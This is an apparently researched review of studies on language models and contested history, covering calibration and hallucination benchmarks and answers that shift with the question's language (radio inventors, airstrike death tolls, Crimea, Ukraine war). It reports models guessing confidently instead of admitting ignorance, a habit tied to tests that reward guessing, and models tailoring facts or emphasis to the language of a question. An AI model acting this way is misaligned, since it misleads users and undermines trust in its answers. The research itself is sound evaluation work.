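ffrench-Constant and colleagues conclude that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. The top of their ranking is weak support for this, since the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, tied with Claude Opus 4.6 to three decimal places. Their human tester makes the point better. This volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question, got 70.5% right, compared with 82.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, yet had a Brier score of 0.105. To match the model's score with 12 points less accuracy,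 the volunteer's confidence must have been a better guide to which answers were right. One person is a small sample, but the result shows how much good confidence can make up for missing knowledge.

Calibration also depends on the type of question. One group of questions asked for facts that a model could not have learned, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026. Models generally recognised that they were guessing and stated about 25% confidence, but they were right more often than that. Another group asked for a specific word from a well-known book, with plausible alternatives, and the worst-calibrated model was severely overconfident on these. A model may therefore be more dangerous when it half remembers a detail than when it knows nothing about it. Questions about history call for many details that a model may half remember, such as the day of a decree, the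 wording of an order or the number of people on a deportation list.

Raising GPT-5's reasoning setting from low to standard improved its score from 0.141 to 0.117, but raising it to high brought no further improvement (0.121).

### How often models guess

Users usually ask a question without requesting a percentage, and the assistant either answers or admits that it doesn't know. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) test that choice for Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. They ask the model for short facts in 42 subjects, without letting it search, and tell it that admitting ignorance is better than getting the answer wrong. Another model then grades each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted.

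The main measure of guessing is what the company calls the hallucination rate:

Hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model did not get fully right. The rest are questions it answered partially or said it could not answer. The October 2026 figures below come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), and the November figures come from its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

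| Model | Published | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | October 2026 | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | October 2026 | 50% |
| GPT-6 Astra | October 2026 | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | November 2026 | 55% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 59% |

Greater accuracy does not make a model more likely to indicate when it lacks an answer. GPT-6.2 Astra had the second-highest accuracy on the test when it came out, but also the highest hallucination rate in the table.

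The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers as a share of the questions a model did not get right, not of all questions. Gemini 4 Carbon got 58% of the questions right, and its rate of 11% on the remaining 42% works out to about 5 wrong answers per hundred questions. Claude Opus 5.5 had a hallucination rate of 50% and scored 48 on the company's combined index, which subtracts the percentage wrong from the percentage right. Together, these figures imply about 65 right answers and 17 wrong ones per hundred questions. Opus therefore gives about seven more right answers per hundred than Carbon, and about a dozen more wrong ones.

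The hallucination rate shows how a model behaves when it lacks the answer, but it doesn't measure calibration. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, is 80% sure of each, and gets 80 right. It is perfectly calibrated, but its hallucination rate is 100% because it attempted all 20 of the questions it got wrong. Another model could reach a very low rate by declining questions that it would probably have answered correctly. A fuller test would also record how sure the model was.

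These figures provide little evidence of how models handle disputes among historians, because the test excludes such disputes by design. Every question must have a single correct answer, and the system that writes the questions revises or removes any that are ambiguous. The test could include a question about the date of the directive that stopped peasants from leaving Ukraine, but it would probably exclude "How many people died in the famine?" All of the original questions were also in English, and many of the sources came from English-speaking countries.

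Comparisons with older results are also unreliable. In 2025 Jackson and colleagues reported a rate of 81% for GPT-5 and 64% for Grok 4, but Artificial Analysis (2026) has since removed questions that were public or had become too easy, revised others that had errors, and added new ones. The current version, described in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, has 3,000 private questions, half as many as the original.

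### Why models guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) trace hallucination to both stages of training. In the first stage, a model learns to predict text. It can learn spelling from patterns in that text, but it can't work out a stranger's birthday from them. If a model can't tell true statements of some kind from false ones, it can't reliably produce the true ones. Kalai and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a model's rate of false statements is at least about twice its error rate at telling true from false. One condition is that false possibilities greatly outnumber true ones.

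"Why Language Models Hallucinate" links the error rate on arbitrary facts to how often each fact appears in the training text. If 20% of the birthdays in that text appear only once, a model that has only been through pretraining should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Many facts in local history appear only once or twice, such as a death toll that a village clerk recorded in a single register.

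This explains why a model lacks an answer, but not why it guesses instead of admitting ignorance. Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers test models after the first stage. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Nine of the ten influential tests they examined gave no credit for admitting ignorance, and the tenth gave partial credit. A developer who trains models to do well on such tests will tend to produce models that guess.

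A penalty for errors changes the incentive. Suppose that a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer costs k points and "I don't know" scores 0. A model whose answer has probability p of being right can expect to score

p − k(1 − p)

Answering beats declining when this is above zero, which means when

p > k / (1 + k)

A tester can rearrange the formula and set the penalty at t / (1 − t), which makes answering worthwhile only when the model's confidence is above t. The table shows the results for a model that is 70% sure of its answer.

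| Penalty for a wrong answer | Answering pays above | Expected score at 70% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.70 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.40 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.20 |
| 9 | 90% | −2.00 |

The same arithmetic helps to compare Gemini 4 Carbon with Claude Opus 5.5. Opus gains about seven points per hundred questions from its extra right answers, but it also gives about a dozen more wrong ones. Carbon therefore scores higher if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 0.6 points. At that penalty, a model should answer whenever it is more than about 38% sure. Someone looking for leads to follow up in an archive might accept Opus's extra errors in return for more answers, but someone checking a date before publication would not.

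Kalai and colleagues recommend stating a confidence threshold in the instructions for each question, for example that the model should answer only if it is more than 75% confident, because a wrong answer loses 3 points. A well-behaved model would then decline more often as the threshold rises, and a tester could check this without asking the model for percentages. The instructions in AA-Omniscience give no threshold, so a model that guesses at 40% confidence may have misjudged what the tester wanted rather than its own knowledge.

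They also argue that separate hallucination tests won't change much while the best-known rankings still reward guessing. One prominent ranking, Artificial Analysis's overall Intelligence Index, has moved in their direction. Its latest version gives accuracy on AA-Omniscience a weight of 10% and a low hallucination rate 5%.

The mathematics shows that guessing is the best strategy under right-or-wrong grading, but not that this grading is the main reason current models guess. The leading developers all compete on much the same tests, yet the rates above range from 4% to 59%, so a developer's training choices must make a large difference.

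Search does not remove the incentive to guess either. A model that finds nothing conclusive still gains from guessing if the grader gives no credit for saying so. Inconclusive searches are common in contested history, where a model may find several figures for the same death toll and no explanation of how they differ.

The theory divides all plausible statements into valid ones and errors, which works for the date of a decree but works badly for the claim that the famine was genocide. Kalai and colleagues accept that "correct", "incorrect" and "I don't know" are incomplete categories. A model trained only on penalties might learn to answer a question about genocide with "I don't know" instead of explaining what historians disagree about.

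### Languages with less training text

The studies so far used English questions. In *Beyond the Final Layer*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured calibration in more than 100 languages, using human-translated multiple-choice questions. They tested eight families of open models, whose internal probabilities anyone can read, and took the probability of the chosen option as the model's confidence.

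Most of the models were worse calibrated outside English. On a test of general knowledge in 15 languages, the expected calibration error of Meta's LLaMA3 was 4.6% in English and averaged 23.1% in the other languages. Its confidence was also worse at separating right answers from wrong ones outside English, with an AUROC of 0.80 in English and an average of 0.64 in the others.

A model's confidence seems to separate right answers from wrong ones better in languages with more text online. In a second test, covering 122 languages, Zhou and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.66 between how well LLaMA3's confidence did this and each language's share of the pages in a large public web archive.

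Training on more languages may narrow the gap in calibration between English and other languages. Qwen2.5, whose training text covered 29 languages, had a calibration error 5.5 points higher in other languages than in English. For its successor Qwen3, which covered 119 languages, the difference was 1.6 points. Qwen3 was also trained on twice as much text, so the extra languages may not be the only cause.

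The direction of the error also varied. LLaMA3 was mostly underconfident outside English, while Aya, a model built for many languages, was overconfident in all of them, including English. A fixed rule such as "trust the assistant less in Ukrainian" would therefore offset Aya's overconfidence but add to LLaMA3's underconfidence.

A low calibration error can also be misleading. LLaMA3's error in Yoruba, a West African language, was only 8.2%, lower than in French or German. But it answered just 27.4% of the Yoruba questions correctly, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, and its confidence was a poor guide to which answers were right. The error was low because the model's low confidence matched its low accuracy, which is of little help to someone asking in Yoruba.

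Part of the problem may lie in the last steps of the model's computation. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and its probabilities normally come from the last one. Zhou and colleagues measured the model's confidence at every layer. In English, calibration kept improving up to the last layer, but in most other languages it was best somewhat earlier, from about the 24th of LLaMA3's 32 layers, and then got worse. They suggest that training centred on English pulls the final layers towards English. The pattern across layers is consistent with that explanation but doesn't prove it. Averaging the confidence from the better layers reduced calibration errors without retraining, which suggests that the models contain better information about their own reliability than their final probabilities show.

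Nearly all of these models were small, with 7 to 14 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and none was a leading commercial assistant, so the gap could be much larger or smaller in today's best models. Still, the findings suggest caution about answers to, for example, a question in Kazakh on the Kazakh famine, where the historical evidence is thin and the model was probably trained on little Kazakh text.

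### Tests on history

HiST-LLM comes closer than any of these tests to the judgements that contested history requires. It draws on the Seshat Global History Databank, which records features of past societies. According to *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), a review of reasoning models in the sciences, the test has 36,000 data points on more than 600 societies, from the Neolithic to the Industrial Revolution. For each feature, the model chooses among four answers: present, inferred present, inferred absent and absent.

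The word "inferred" means this tests whether a model can identify the kind of evidence behind a fact, as well as recall the fact. Suppose no law code survives from an ancient kingdom, but letters from a neighbouring state mention that the kingdom's judges consulted one. The right answer would be "inferred present". A model that chose "present" would be right that the kingdom had a law code, but would miss that historians know this only from indirect evidence.

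*LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models across academic disciplines, reports that seven models from the OpenAI, Llama and Gemini families scored between 33.6% and 46% in 2024, when guessing would give 25%. A model that always correctly identified whether a feature was present, but chose at random between the direct and inferred versions of the answer, would score about 50%. Even the best model scored lower than that, so it must often have been wrong about whether the feature was present, not just about how to grade the evidence.

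These scores are now dated. *Reasoning4Sciences* (June 2026) found that tests on history and archaeology had mostly used general models such as GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 and Gemini 2.5, and that nobody had systematically compared reasoning models with ordinary ones on them. That comparison would be useful because reasoning models adjusted their confidence much better on LifeEval. Factual recall has improved. The best accuracy on the original AA-Omniscience questions in 2025 was 39%, and Gemini 4 Carbon reached 58% in 2026 on a set that excluded questions that had become too easy. The old HiST-LLM scores probably understate what current models know about the past, but they don't show whether models have become better at telling direct evidence from inference.

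*Can LLMs Act as Historians?* (2026) introduced ProHist-Bench, a newer test that compares models with historians. It is built around the Chinese imperial examination, which selected officials for the state. About 20 history professors and doctoral students provided the human scores, some working from memory and others with reference works. The best models were competitive at historical reasoning and at writing the policy essays the examination required. They fell far behind the historians who used reference works at explaining historical terms and answering factual questions.

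A model with its own access to sources might close some of that gap. But the pattern is awkward for readers because they can more easily judge whether an essay is well argued than whether its terms and dates are right. A model can write a persuasive account of a dispute and still be wrong about who held which view.

High scores on history tests can also mislead, because a user's question about a disputed event may have all the features that made models' scores drop sharply in Hutchinson's comparison of such tests. If the hard-easy effect also holds for these questions, a model's confidence will fall less than its accuracy, and the model will be most overconfident where the user most needs a warning. This prediction comes from studies of other subjects. Scores on HiST-LLM and ProHist-Bench cannot confirm it because they measure the quality of models' answers, not the models' confidence in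 them.

HiST-LLM's four categories would allow a simple check. An evaluator could ask a model how likely it is that each society had a given feature, then compare its confidence where the databank records direct evidence with its confidence where specialists inferred the answer. If the model were equally confident in both cases, its confidence would not reflect the difference between what the sources state and what historians have inferred from them.

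## How the language of a question changes the history in the answer

A model's confidence is often less reliable outside English, and its answers about history can change with the language of the question. Researchers have found this cross-lingual inconsistency in answers about inventions, airstrikes, disputed islands and the war in Ukraine. The studies measure several different things, so their findings don't necessarily mean that a model holds one view in Russian and another in Ukrainian.

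A model asked about the famine of 1932–33 might put the deaths in Ukraine at 4 million when asked in Ukrainian and 2 million when asked in Russian, which would be a difference of fact. Both answers might give 4 million while only the Ukrainian one mentions the ban on peasants leaving, which would be a difference of emphasis. Or the model might rate the statement "The famine was genocide" at 8 out of 10 in Ukrainian and 6 in Russian. That could reflect two views of the famine, or a tendency to give any statement a higher rating in Ukrainian.

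### Who invented the radio?

The largest of these studies, *Same question, different history*, mainly concerns emphasis. Russia honours Alexander Popov as the inventor of the radio with a national Radio Day, while Italy credits Guglielmo Marconi. Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models, including GPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, about 21 such disputes in 12 languages. Some questions were open ("Who invented the radio?") and others named two candidates. Each model answered every question five times, for a total of about 75,900 answers. A different language model from the one that wrote each answer then recorded which inventors the answer named and whether it acknowledged a dispute.

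Only 4.6% of the answers credited one inventor as settled fact and mentioned no rival. Another 34.9% favoured one inventor but acknowledged a rival or a dispute, and 60.5% treated the credit as open. The 4.6% figure makes the answers look a little better than they are, because more than four-fifths of the questions already named two candidates. When the question named nobody, as it will when people have never heard of a dispute, 11.2% of the answers left out every rival. The rate also varied by invention, from zero for calculus to 23.6% for insulin.

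The language of the question changed which inventors appeared.

| Inventor | Invention | Home language | Named when asked in that language | Named when asked in others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander Popov | Radio | Russian | 85% | 48% |
| Bi Sheng | Movable-type printing | Chinese | 98% | 79% |
| Alberto Santos-Dumont | Airplane | Portuguese | 81% | 66% |
| Philipp Reis | Telephone | German | 65% | 51% |
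| Antonio Meucci | Telephone | Italian | 89% | 83% |
| Wright brothers | Airplane | English | 99% | 98% |
| Nicolae Paulescu | Insulin | Romanian | 68% | 69% |

Overall, asking in the language of an inventor's country raised the odds of naming that inventor by about 80%. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so the effect on the percentage depends on the starting point. An inventor who would otherwise appear in 50% of answers would appear in 64%, and one who would appear in 90% would appear in 94%. The average increase was only 6.3 percentage points because many of the inventors are famous enough to appear in nearly every answer in any language. The odds tripled for questions that named no candidates.

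A model can admit a dispute and still give a slanted account, as the answers about the radio show. In 99.2% of them the model acknowledged that the credit was disputed or shared, yet about half of the answers in languages other than Russian never mentioned Popov. Such an answer might credit Marconi, add that some people credit Nikola Tesla, and be accurate in every sentence. The reader would learn that there is a dispute but not that Russia credits Popov. An evaluator who only checked whether answers acknowledged disagreement would give nearly all the radio answers full marks.

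English speakers may be the least likely to notice that the answer changes with the language of the question. The Wright brothers, Alexander Graham Bell and Isaac Newton appear in almost every answer in every language, while several of their rivals appear most reliably in answers in the rivals' own languages.

Some of the smaller differences may be noise. Guey and colleagues included magnetic resonance imaging as a control and expected no effect, because English is the home language of all three main claimants to its invention. English questions still produced those names 2 to 4 points more often. Meucci's 6-point gain is close to that range, while Popov's 37-point gain is far above it. A few inventors, such as Paulescu, gained nothing when the question was in their own language.

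The cause is unclear. Guey and colleagues counted each country's commemorations of its inventors, such as holidays, stamps and statues, and found that the language effect grew with the count. But Choe Yun-ui, a Korean claimant to the invention of printing, gained 11 points in Korean despite having no such honours. The length of an inventor's Wikipedia article in each language explained almost none of the effect. The cause is probably something broader in each language's text, such as how prominently news and schoolbooks feature these people, but the researchers had no access to the models' training data.

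Emphasis can also change when the prompt includes the source. In *The Language You Ask In*, Smirnov (2026) asked for an analysis of the same Ukrainian civil society document in equivalent Russian and Ukrainian prompts, and the analyses diverged. The text was the same both times, so differences in what the model had memorised about the document can't easily explain this. *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024) reports that the same model also made different moral assessments of political figures when prompted in different official UN languages.

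### Two death tolls for the same airstrike

The clearest evidence that a model can give different facts in different languages comes from GPT-3.5, a now outdated model that powered early versions of ChatGPT. Steinert and Kazenwadel (2025), in *How user language affects conflict fatality estimates in ChatGPT*, chose 50 Israeli airstrikes on Palestinians and 50 Turkish airstrikes on Kurds. For each strike, they gave the model the date and place and asked 50 times in each side's language how many people had died.

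The model's death tolls were on average 34% lower in Hebrew than in Arabic, and 33% lower in Turkish than in Kurdish, with margins of 11 and 12 points. Each percentage is relative to the midpoint of the two figures being compared, so an Arabic answer of 10 deaths would correspond to a Hebrew answer of about 7. The model was also more likely to deny that the strike had happened, or to describe something else, when asked in the attacker's language. It often answered questions in Turkish about Turkish strikes by describing an incident in which Kurdish militants killed 13 Turkish captives in a cave. Counting such answers as zero deaths would raise the average gap above 50%.

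The figures were higher in the victims' language in both conflicts, and the amount of text in each language can't be the main reason. Arabic has far more speakers than Hebrew, but Kurdish has far fewer than Turkish.

Steinert and Kazenwadel used Arabic news reports from the days after the Israeli strikes to check whether the model was repeating each side's official count. The reports agreed with an international dataset of violent events, and the model's figures were higher than those in the reports in both Arabic and Hebrew. The researchers suggest instead that GPT-3.5 couldn't match a particular strike to its death toll and used numbers from deadlier attacks, which get more coverage in the victims' language. If so, the lower figure in Hebrew was not necessarily less accurate. The model had no reliable figure in either language, and the discrepancy would have disappeared if it had said so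 in both.

The answers also differed in emphasis. When the researchers asked more generally what had happened in an Israeli strike, the Arabic answers mentioned children being killed six times as often as the Hebrew ones, while the Hebrew answers used the word "terrorist" more than six times as often.

A check with GPT-4 on ten strikes from each conflict found a gap in the same direction, although GPT-4 gave exact figures less often. Neither result shows how large the gap would be in a current model, particularly one that can search.

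### When the test forbids "it depends"

Cocu, Cristia and Dumitran (2025), in *A Cross-Lingual Analysis of Bias in Large Language Models Using Romanian History*, gave 13 models 14 statements in Romanian, Hungarian, Russian and English. One was that Transylvania, which Hungary and Romania both claimed, was predominantly Romanian in 1918. The models answered yes or no to each statement, then rated it from 1 to 10, then wrote an essay about its accuracy.

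Answers in the four languages were in near agreement that Ion Antonescu's wartime regime was responsible for the crimes of the Holocaust in Romania. They differed more on statements related to national narratives. On a scale where 1 means full agreement with the consensus across all models and languages, the Hungarian answers scored 0.38 on Transylvania's population. The Russian answers scored 0.15 on whether the dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu's early contributions to people's welfare were "irrefutable".

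But the models' answers were also inconsistent within a single language. Across four identical runs, their yes-or-no answers stayed the same in 75% of cases in English and Hungarian, 78% in Romanian and 81% in Russian. They sometimes answered yes to a statement and then gave it a low rating.

Part of this instability may be uncertainty that the test gave models no way to express. Its instructions told models to pick the closest option if they lacked information and added, "do not answer 'It depends'". But "it depends" would be a reasonable reply to several of the statements, including that the 1920 peace treaty was a historical injustice to Hungarians. Suppose a model assigns "yes" a 60% chance of being right and so answers "yes" 60% of the time. It would give four identical answers only about 16% of the time, even though its estimate never changed.

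Kim and Kim (2025), in *A Dual-Layered Evaluation of Geopolitical and Cultural Bias in LLMs*, show how much a question's format matters. They asked five older models, from developers in South Korea, China, Japan and the United States, about four East Asian disputes: two over island groups, one over Japan's wartime sexual slavery of Korean women, and one over whether the ancient kingdom of Goguryeo belongs to Korean or Chinese history. They posed each dispute as an open question, a request for a historian's verdict, a true-or-false statement and a choice between two countries.

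Bllossom, a small Korean model, gave a neutral or unusable answer to 12 of the 16 open questions but took a side on 46 of the other 48 questions. When a question in Korean required it to choose between the countries, it assigned Goguryeo's legacy to Korea, but it also answered yes when asked in Korean whether it was true that the legacy belonged to China. A tendency to agree with whatever a question states would explain this better than any view about Goguryeo, although with only one answer per question it could also be chance.

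The same study separates the effect of a model's origin from that of the question's language. Bllossom's answers on disputes involving Korea mostly favoured Korea, whatever the language. Answers from Qwen1.5, a Chinese model, varied more with the language. Among its answers that took a side on Goguryeo, all those in Chinese and Korean favoured China, while five of the six in Japanese and English favoured Korea. The Korean answers show that a language does not always bring out its own country's account. The study covers only four disputes and mostly small models, so it is better evidence against simple explanations than evidence of how current assistants behave.

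### The war in Ukraine in 112 languages

One way to deal with a general readiness to agree is to put opposing statements in pairs. Chupilkin (2026), in *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, wrote ten pairs about the war in Ukraine. For example, one statement attributed Russia's 2022 invasion mainly to concerns about its security, and its partner to ambitions to dominate Ukraine. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash each rated all 20 statements ten times in 112 languages, which produced 67,200 ratings. The measure was

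Balance = average agreement with pro-Russian statements − average agreement with pro-Ukrainian statements

on a scale from −100 to 100. If a model adds ten points to every rating in Swahili, the extra points cancel out.

The balance was negative in every language, meaning that the models always leaned towards Ukraine, but the size of the lean varied. The balance was −70.5 in Ukrainian, −53.9 in Swedish, −45.0 in Russian and −42.7 in Mandarin Chinese. It was weakest, at −27.3, in Sango, a language of the Central African Republic. Chupilkin then assigned each country the average balance for its official languages. Countries whose languages produced answers more favourable to Russia tended to have publics that viewed Russia more favourably (a correlation of 0.57 across 35 countries). Among 41 donor countries, those whose languages produced such answers also tended to give Ukraine less aid relative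 to their economies (a correlation of −0.71).

Even with paired statements, a model that understands a language poorly may rate both kinds closer to the middle of the scale, which would move the balance towards zero and look like sympathy for Russia. This could explain some of the results in languages with little text online, and perhaps part of the correlation with aid, since many large donors are rich countries whose languages are well represented online. It does not explain the results in Russian and Chinese well, because both languages have plenty of text. Chupilkin suggests that wartime messaging has entered the training data, possibly through state media, but does not trace any of it.

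These ratings measure how strongly the models agreed with selected arguments, and several pairs concern policy or justice rather than fact. They don't show that a model would give a Russian speaker a different account of what happened in February 2022. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which compared five models in three languages on two political questionnaires, also warns against attributing such gaps to language alone, since they may partly reflect the form of the questionnaire.

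### Who owns Crimea?

*This Land is {Your, My} Land* (Li, Haider and Callison-Burch, 2023) introduced BorderLines, a test of 251 disputed territories with questions in 49 languages. Each question asks which of the rival countries a territory belongs to, and is written in English and in each claimant's language. Where one country clearly controlled the territory, an early version of GPT-4 named that country 76.9% of the time when asked in its language and 63.2% of the time when asked in its rivals' languages.

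When asked in Russian whether Crimea is a territory of Russia or Ukraine, GPT-4 chose Russia and added that other countries recognise the peninsula as Ukraine's. When asked in Ukrainian, it chose Ukraine and added that Russia's annexation was illegal. The question can be about control or legal right, and GPT-4 may have answered the first in Russian and the second in Ukrainian. Russia has controlled Crimea since 2014, but most countries consider it part of Ukraine. Someone who read only the chosen country would think the answers contradicted each other on a fact, but the full answers differ mainly in which point comes first.

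The gap also changed with the instructions. It shrank to 74.6% against 67.7% when GPT-4 had to answer as a UN peacekeeper, and both answers on Crimea became "Ukraine". It grew to 80.6% against 60.3% when GPT-4 had to answer as a citizen of the country whose language the question used. This suggests that the language of a question works partly as a cue about whose viewpoint to take.

Cues of that kind can have large effects without any change of language. In *Geopolitical biases in LLMs*, Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues (2025) wrote two opposing national accounts of each of 109 historical events involving the United States, Britain, China and the Soviet Union. Models had to pick one account, call both wrong, or call both equally correct. For events between the United States and China, GPT-4o-mini chose the American account 81% of the time, and 83% when asked to be unbiased. When told to answer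 as a Chinese patriot, it chose the Chinese account 95% of the time, up from 19%. The country names attached to the accounts evidently mattered as well as the contents, since the model rejected both accounts in 7% of cases when the names were correct and in 43% when the researchers swapped them.

### Translation error

A model may interpret a question differently once it is translated. Pelevina and Mervaala (2026), in *Whose story wins?*, asked ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Mistral about Nordic history and politics in Finnish, Swedish and English. One set of questions asked who was responsible for "climate obstructionism", meaning efforts to delay action on climate change. ChatGPT and DeepSeek misread the Finnish term as obstructing climate change itself, which is almost the opposite. Adding the English term in brackets solved the problem. A researcher who only counted the companies and governments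 named in the answers might have mistaken this error for a distinctively Finnish view of who was to blame.

Pelevina and Mervaala found that the language of a question only occasionally affected the answer, and that its wording had a larger effect. When they asked how NATO's growing presence in the region undermined the security of Indigenous peoples, the answers focused on land use and the marginalisation of local voices. When they asked how it improved their security, ChatGPT and Mistral wrote about better infrastructure, healthcare and communications. If a slightly leading word can change the answer within one language, a translation that is slightly more leading than the original could make answers differ between languages.

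The other studies guard against translation error to different degrees. Steinert and Kazenwadel had native speakers check a sample of questions and answers, and a number of deaths is hard to distort in translation. Guey and colleagues used short questions about named people. The effect they found remained, at 49% higher odds, when they counted only inventors whose home languages use the Latin alphabet, so recognising names in different scripts does not fully explain it. Li and colleagues translated one template into each language and inserted the place names, which kept the wording constant but could produce bad grammar.

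Chupilkin's study is the most vulnerable to translation errors. Software translated the statements and checked the translations, and nobody independently confirmed that they were equivalent. The results depend heavily on words such as "primarily" and "substantial", which may be stronger in one language than in another. Removing any one pair of statements barely changed the ranking of countries, so no single bad translation explains the pattern. But consistently poor translation into one language could still distort that language's score.

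Changing the language of a question sometimes has little effect on the answer. In *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026), models scored the historical trajectories of countries, and translating the prompts hardly affected the scores for the five countries tested. The models often reasoned in English whatever language the prompt was in. That may make answers more consistent, but a user who asks in another language may then get an account based on the same mostly English and Western sources.

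Guey and colleagues propose asking questions in Russian and requiring answers in English, which would help to explain these differences. Models in their study replied in the language of the question 99.2% of the time, so the researchers can't tell whether the language affects the information a model draws on or what it includes in its answer. The proposed experiment would separate these two effects.

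### Fault or fair adaptation?

Users would want some answers to differ by language. Kim and Kim also asked models 70 factual questions about "your country", such as its international dialling code. The answers depended more on the language of the question than on the origin of the model. +82 is a sensible guess when someone asks for the code in Korean. An assistant can also choose examples that its readers know, or explain at length an event that readers elsewhere learned about at school. Guey and colleagues accept that hearing about Popov may serve a Russian user well, but they object that users aren't told the answer depends on the language.

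Li and colleagues accept that people may want answers suited to their cultural norms, but think it is wrong for a model to give different people different facts based on what it predicts they would like to hear. The same argument applies to confidence. The evidence that Stalin signed a particular directive does not become stronger when someone asks about it in Ukrainian, so the model's confidence shouldn't change either.

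The Brier score shows what such a change costs. Suppose a model gives a claim probability p₁ in one language and p₂ in another, with an average of p̄, and let y be 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Then

[(p₁ − y)² + (p₂ − y)²] / 2 = (p̄ − y)² + (p₁ − p₂)² / 4

The last term penalizes disagreement between the answers by the same amount whether the claim is true or false. If the model assigns the claim a probability of 90% in Ukrainian and 50% in Russian, its average score is 0.04 worse than if it had assigned 70% in both. An evaluator can therefore identify this part of the error without knowing what happened. Finding out why the answers differ would be more useful than averaging them, since the model may have better information in one of the languages.

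The formula works only if the claim means the same thing in both languages. A difference in ratings of "historical injustice" may reflect differences in the phrase's meaning more than differences in the model's view of the past.

An assistant has more freedom in what it emphasizes, because no answer can include everything. But an omission is a fault when it would change what a reasonable reader concludes. *The Rashomon Wikipedia* (2026) compares accounts of Bessarabia, a region that the Soviet Union took from Romania in 1940. The Romanian edition of Wikipedia consistently mentions Soviet deportations, while the Russian edition largely leaves them out. An assistant that followed the Russian edition when answering in Russian could give readers a badly incomplete account without saying anything false.

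The language of a question is also a poor guide to who is asking. Many Ukrainians speak Russian, and many Kurds in Turkey speak Turkish. An assistant that matches its account of history to that language would give them the version favoured by the other side of their conflict.

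## How national narratives reach a model's answers

A national narrative is the account of the past that a country's schools, media and commemorations promote. Asking a model a question in a country's language sometimes moves its answer closer to that country's narrative, but comparing answers across languages can't show where the narrative came from. It could come from the model's training text, the pages it finds when it searches, or its developer's choices, some of which the law requires. Training text is the best-studied of these sources, although most of the research concerns present-day politics.

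### State media in the training text

In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced this route in six studies, five of them about China. The Communist Party's Publicity Department scripts some of the news that Chinese outlets publish, and an official study app, Xuexi Qiangguo, circulates other approved articles. The researchers call both kinds state-coordinated media.

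Companies rarely disclose their training data, so the researchers searched CulturaX, an open collection of web text with 189.5 million Chinese documents. The project's web page *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?* explains the method. The researchers split each document into runs of five words and compared these with the runs in state-coordinated articles, scoring the overlap from 0 (no runs in common) to 1 (the same runs in the same proportions). A score of 0.2 or more counted as a match. Two texts of equal length with no repeated phrases score 0.2 when they share a fifth of their runs, so a match could be a reprint or a page that quotes official wording at length.

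About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese text, roughly 41 times the share from Chinese Wikipedia. Of the documents that mentioned the Party's plenums (meetings of its Central Committee), 24% matched. Only about 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, according to UC San Diego's *Governments May Shape What AI Chatbots Say by Shaping the Web*. The rest had spread to other websites, and a model can learn from every copy.

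The researchers then tested commercial models for traces of this material by giving them the first half of distinctive state-coordinated phrases. The models completed 3% to 10% of these phrases, a rate at least as high as for ordinary phrases from CulturaX. This suggests the models had seen the wording in training, though they could have learned some of it from critics who quoted it.

To test whether propaganda in the training text changes a model's answers, the researchers continued training the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, on different sets of Chinese documents. They then asked each resulting model about China's leaders, institutions and politics. After as few as 6,400 state-coordinated documents, the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's in nearly 80% of comparisons, against about 50% if the training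 had no effect. Scripted news shifted the answers more than other state media, which shifted them more than general Chinese web text, so additional training on Chinese text can't explain the whole shift. The effect also spread to other languages, most strongly to those with similar writing systems.

This is the only direct experimental evidence in the six studies that state media changes a model's answers. It shows how often the answers became more favourable, but not by how much. The experiment also used a small, old model and added the documents at the end of its training. The same documents might matter less if they were scattered through the training of a much larger model, and post-training could strengthen or weaken their effect.

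Two further studies audited commercial models. Nine raters compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions in Chinese and English without knowing which was which, and judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China 75.3% of the time. For questions that weren't about China, the result was no different from chance, so the Chinese answers weren't simply more positive about everything. Questions from real users and tests of other models gave similar results. Waight and colleagues controlled the language of the question, so the audits show that language affects the answer, but not that state media is the reason, because Chinese and English text differ in many other ways. For example, censorship removes criticism, and that alone could make Chinese answers more favourable.

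The sixth study, *Cross-National Audit*, covered 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its language. The researchers put about 135 questions on each country's leaders and institutions to each model, in both English and the national language. They then translated the answers so that another model could compare each pair in a single language. Answers in the national language tended to be more favourable to the government than answers in English where the press was less free, but there was little difference where it was freest. The researchers acknowledge that this is a correlation. Countries with little press freedom may differ from the others in ways that also affect a model, such as how much text they put online.

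The original audits used models from 2023 and 2024, but the researchers have since found the same patterns in newer ones, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The newer cross-national audit leaves out any question that a model refused in either language. GPT-5.5 refused 2.5% of the questions and DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, refused 33.6%, so DeepSeek's result describes only the two-thirds it answered.

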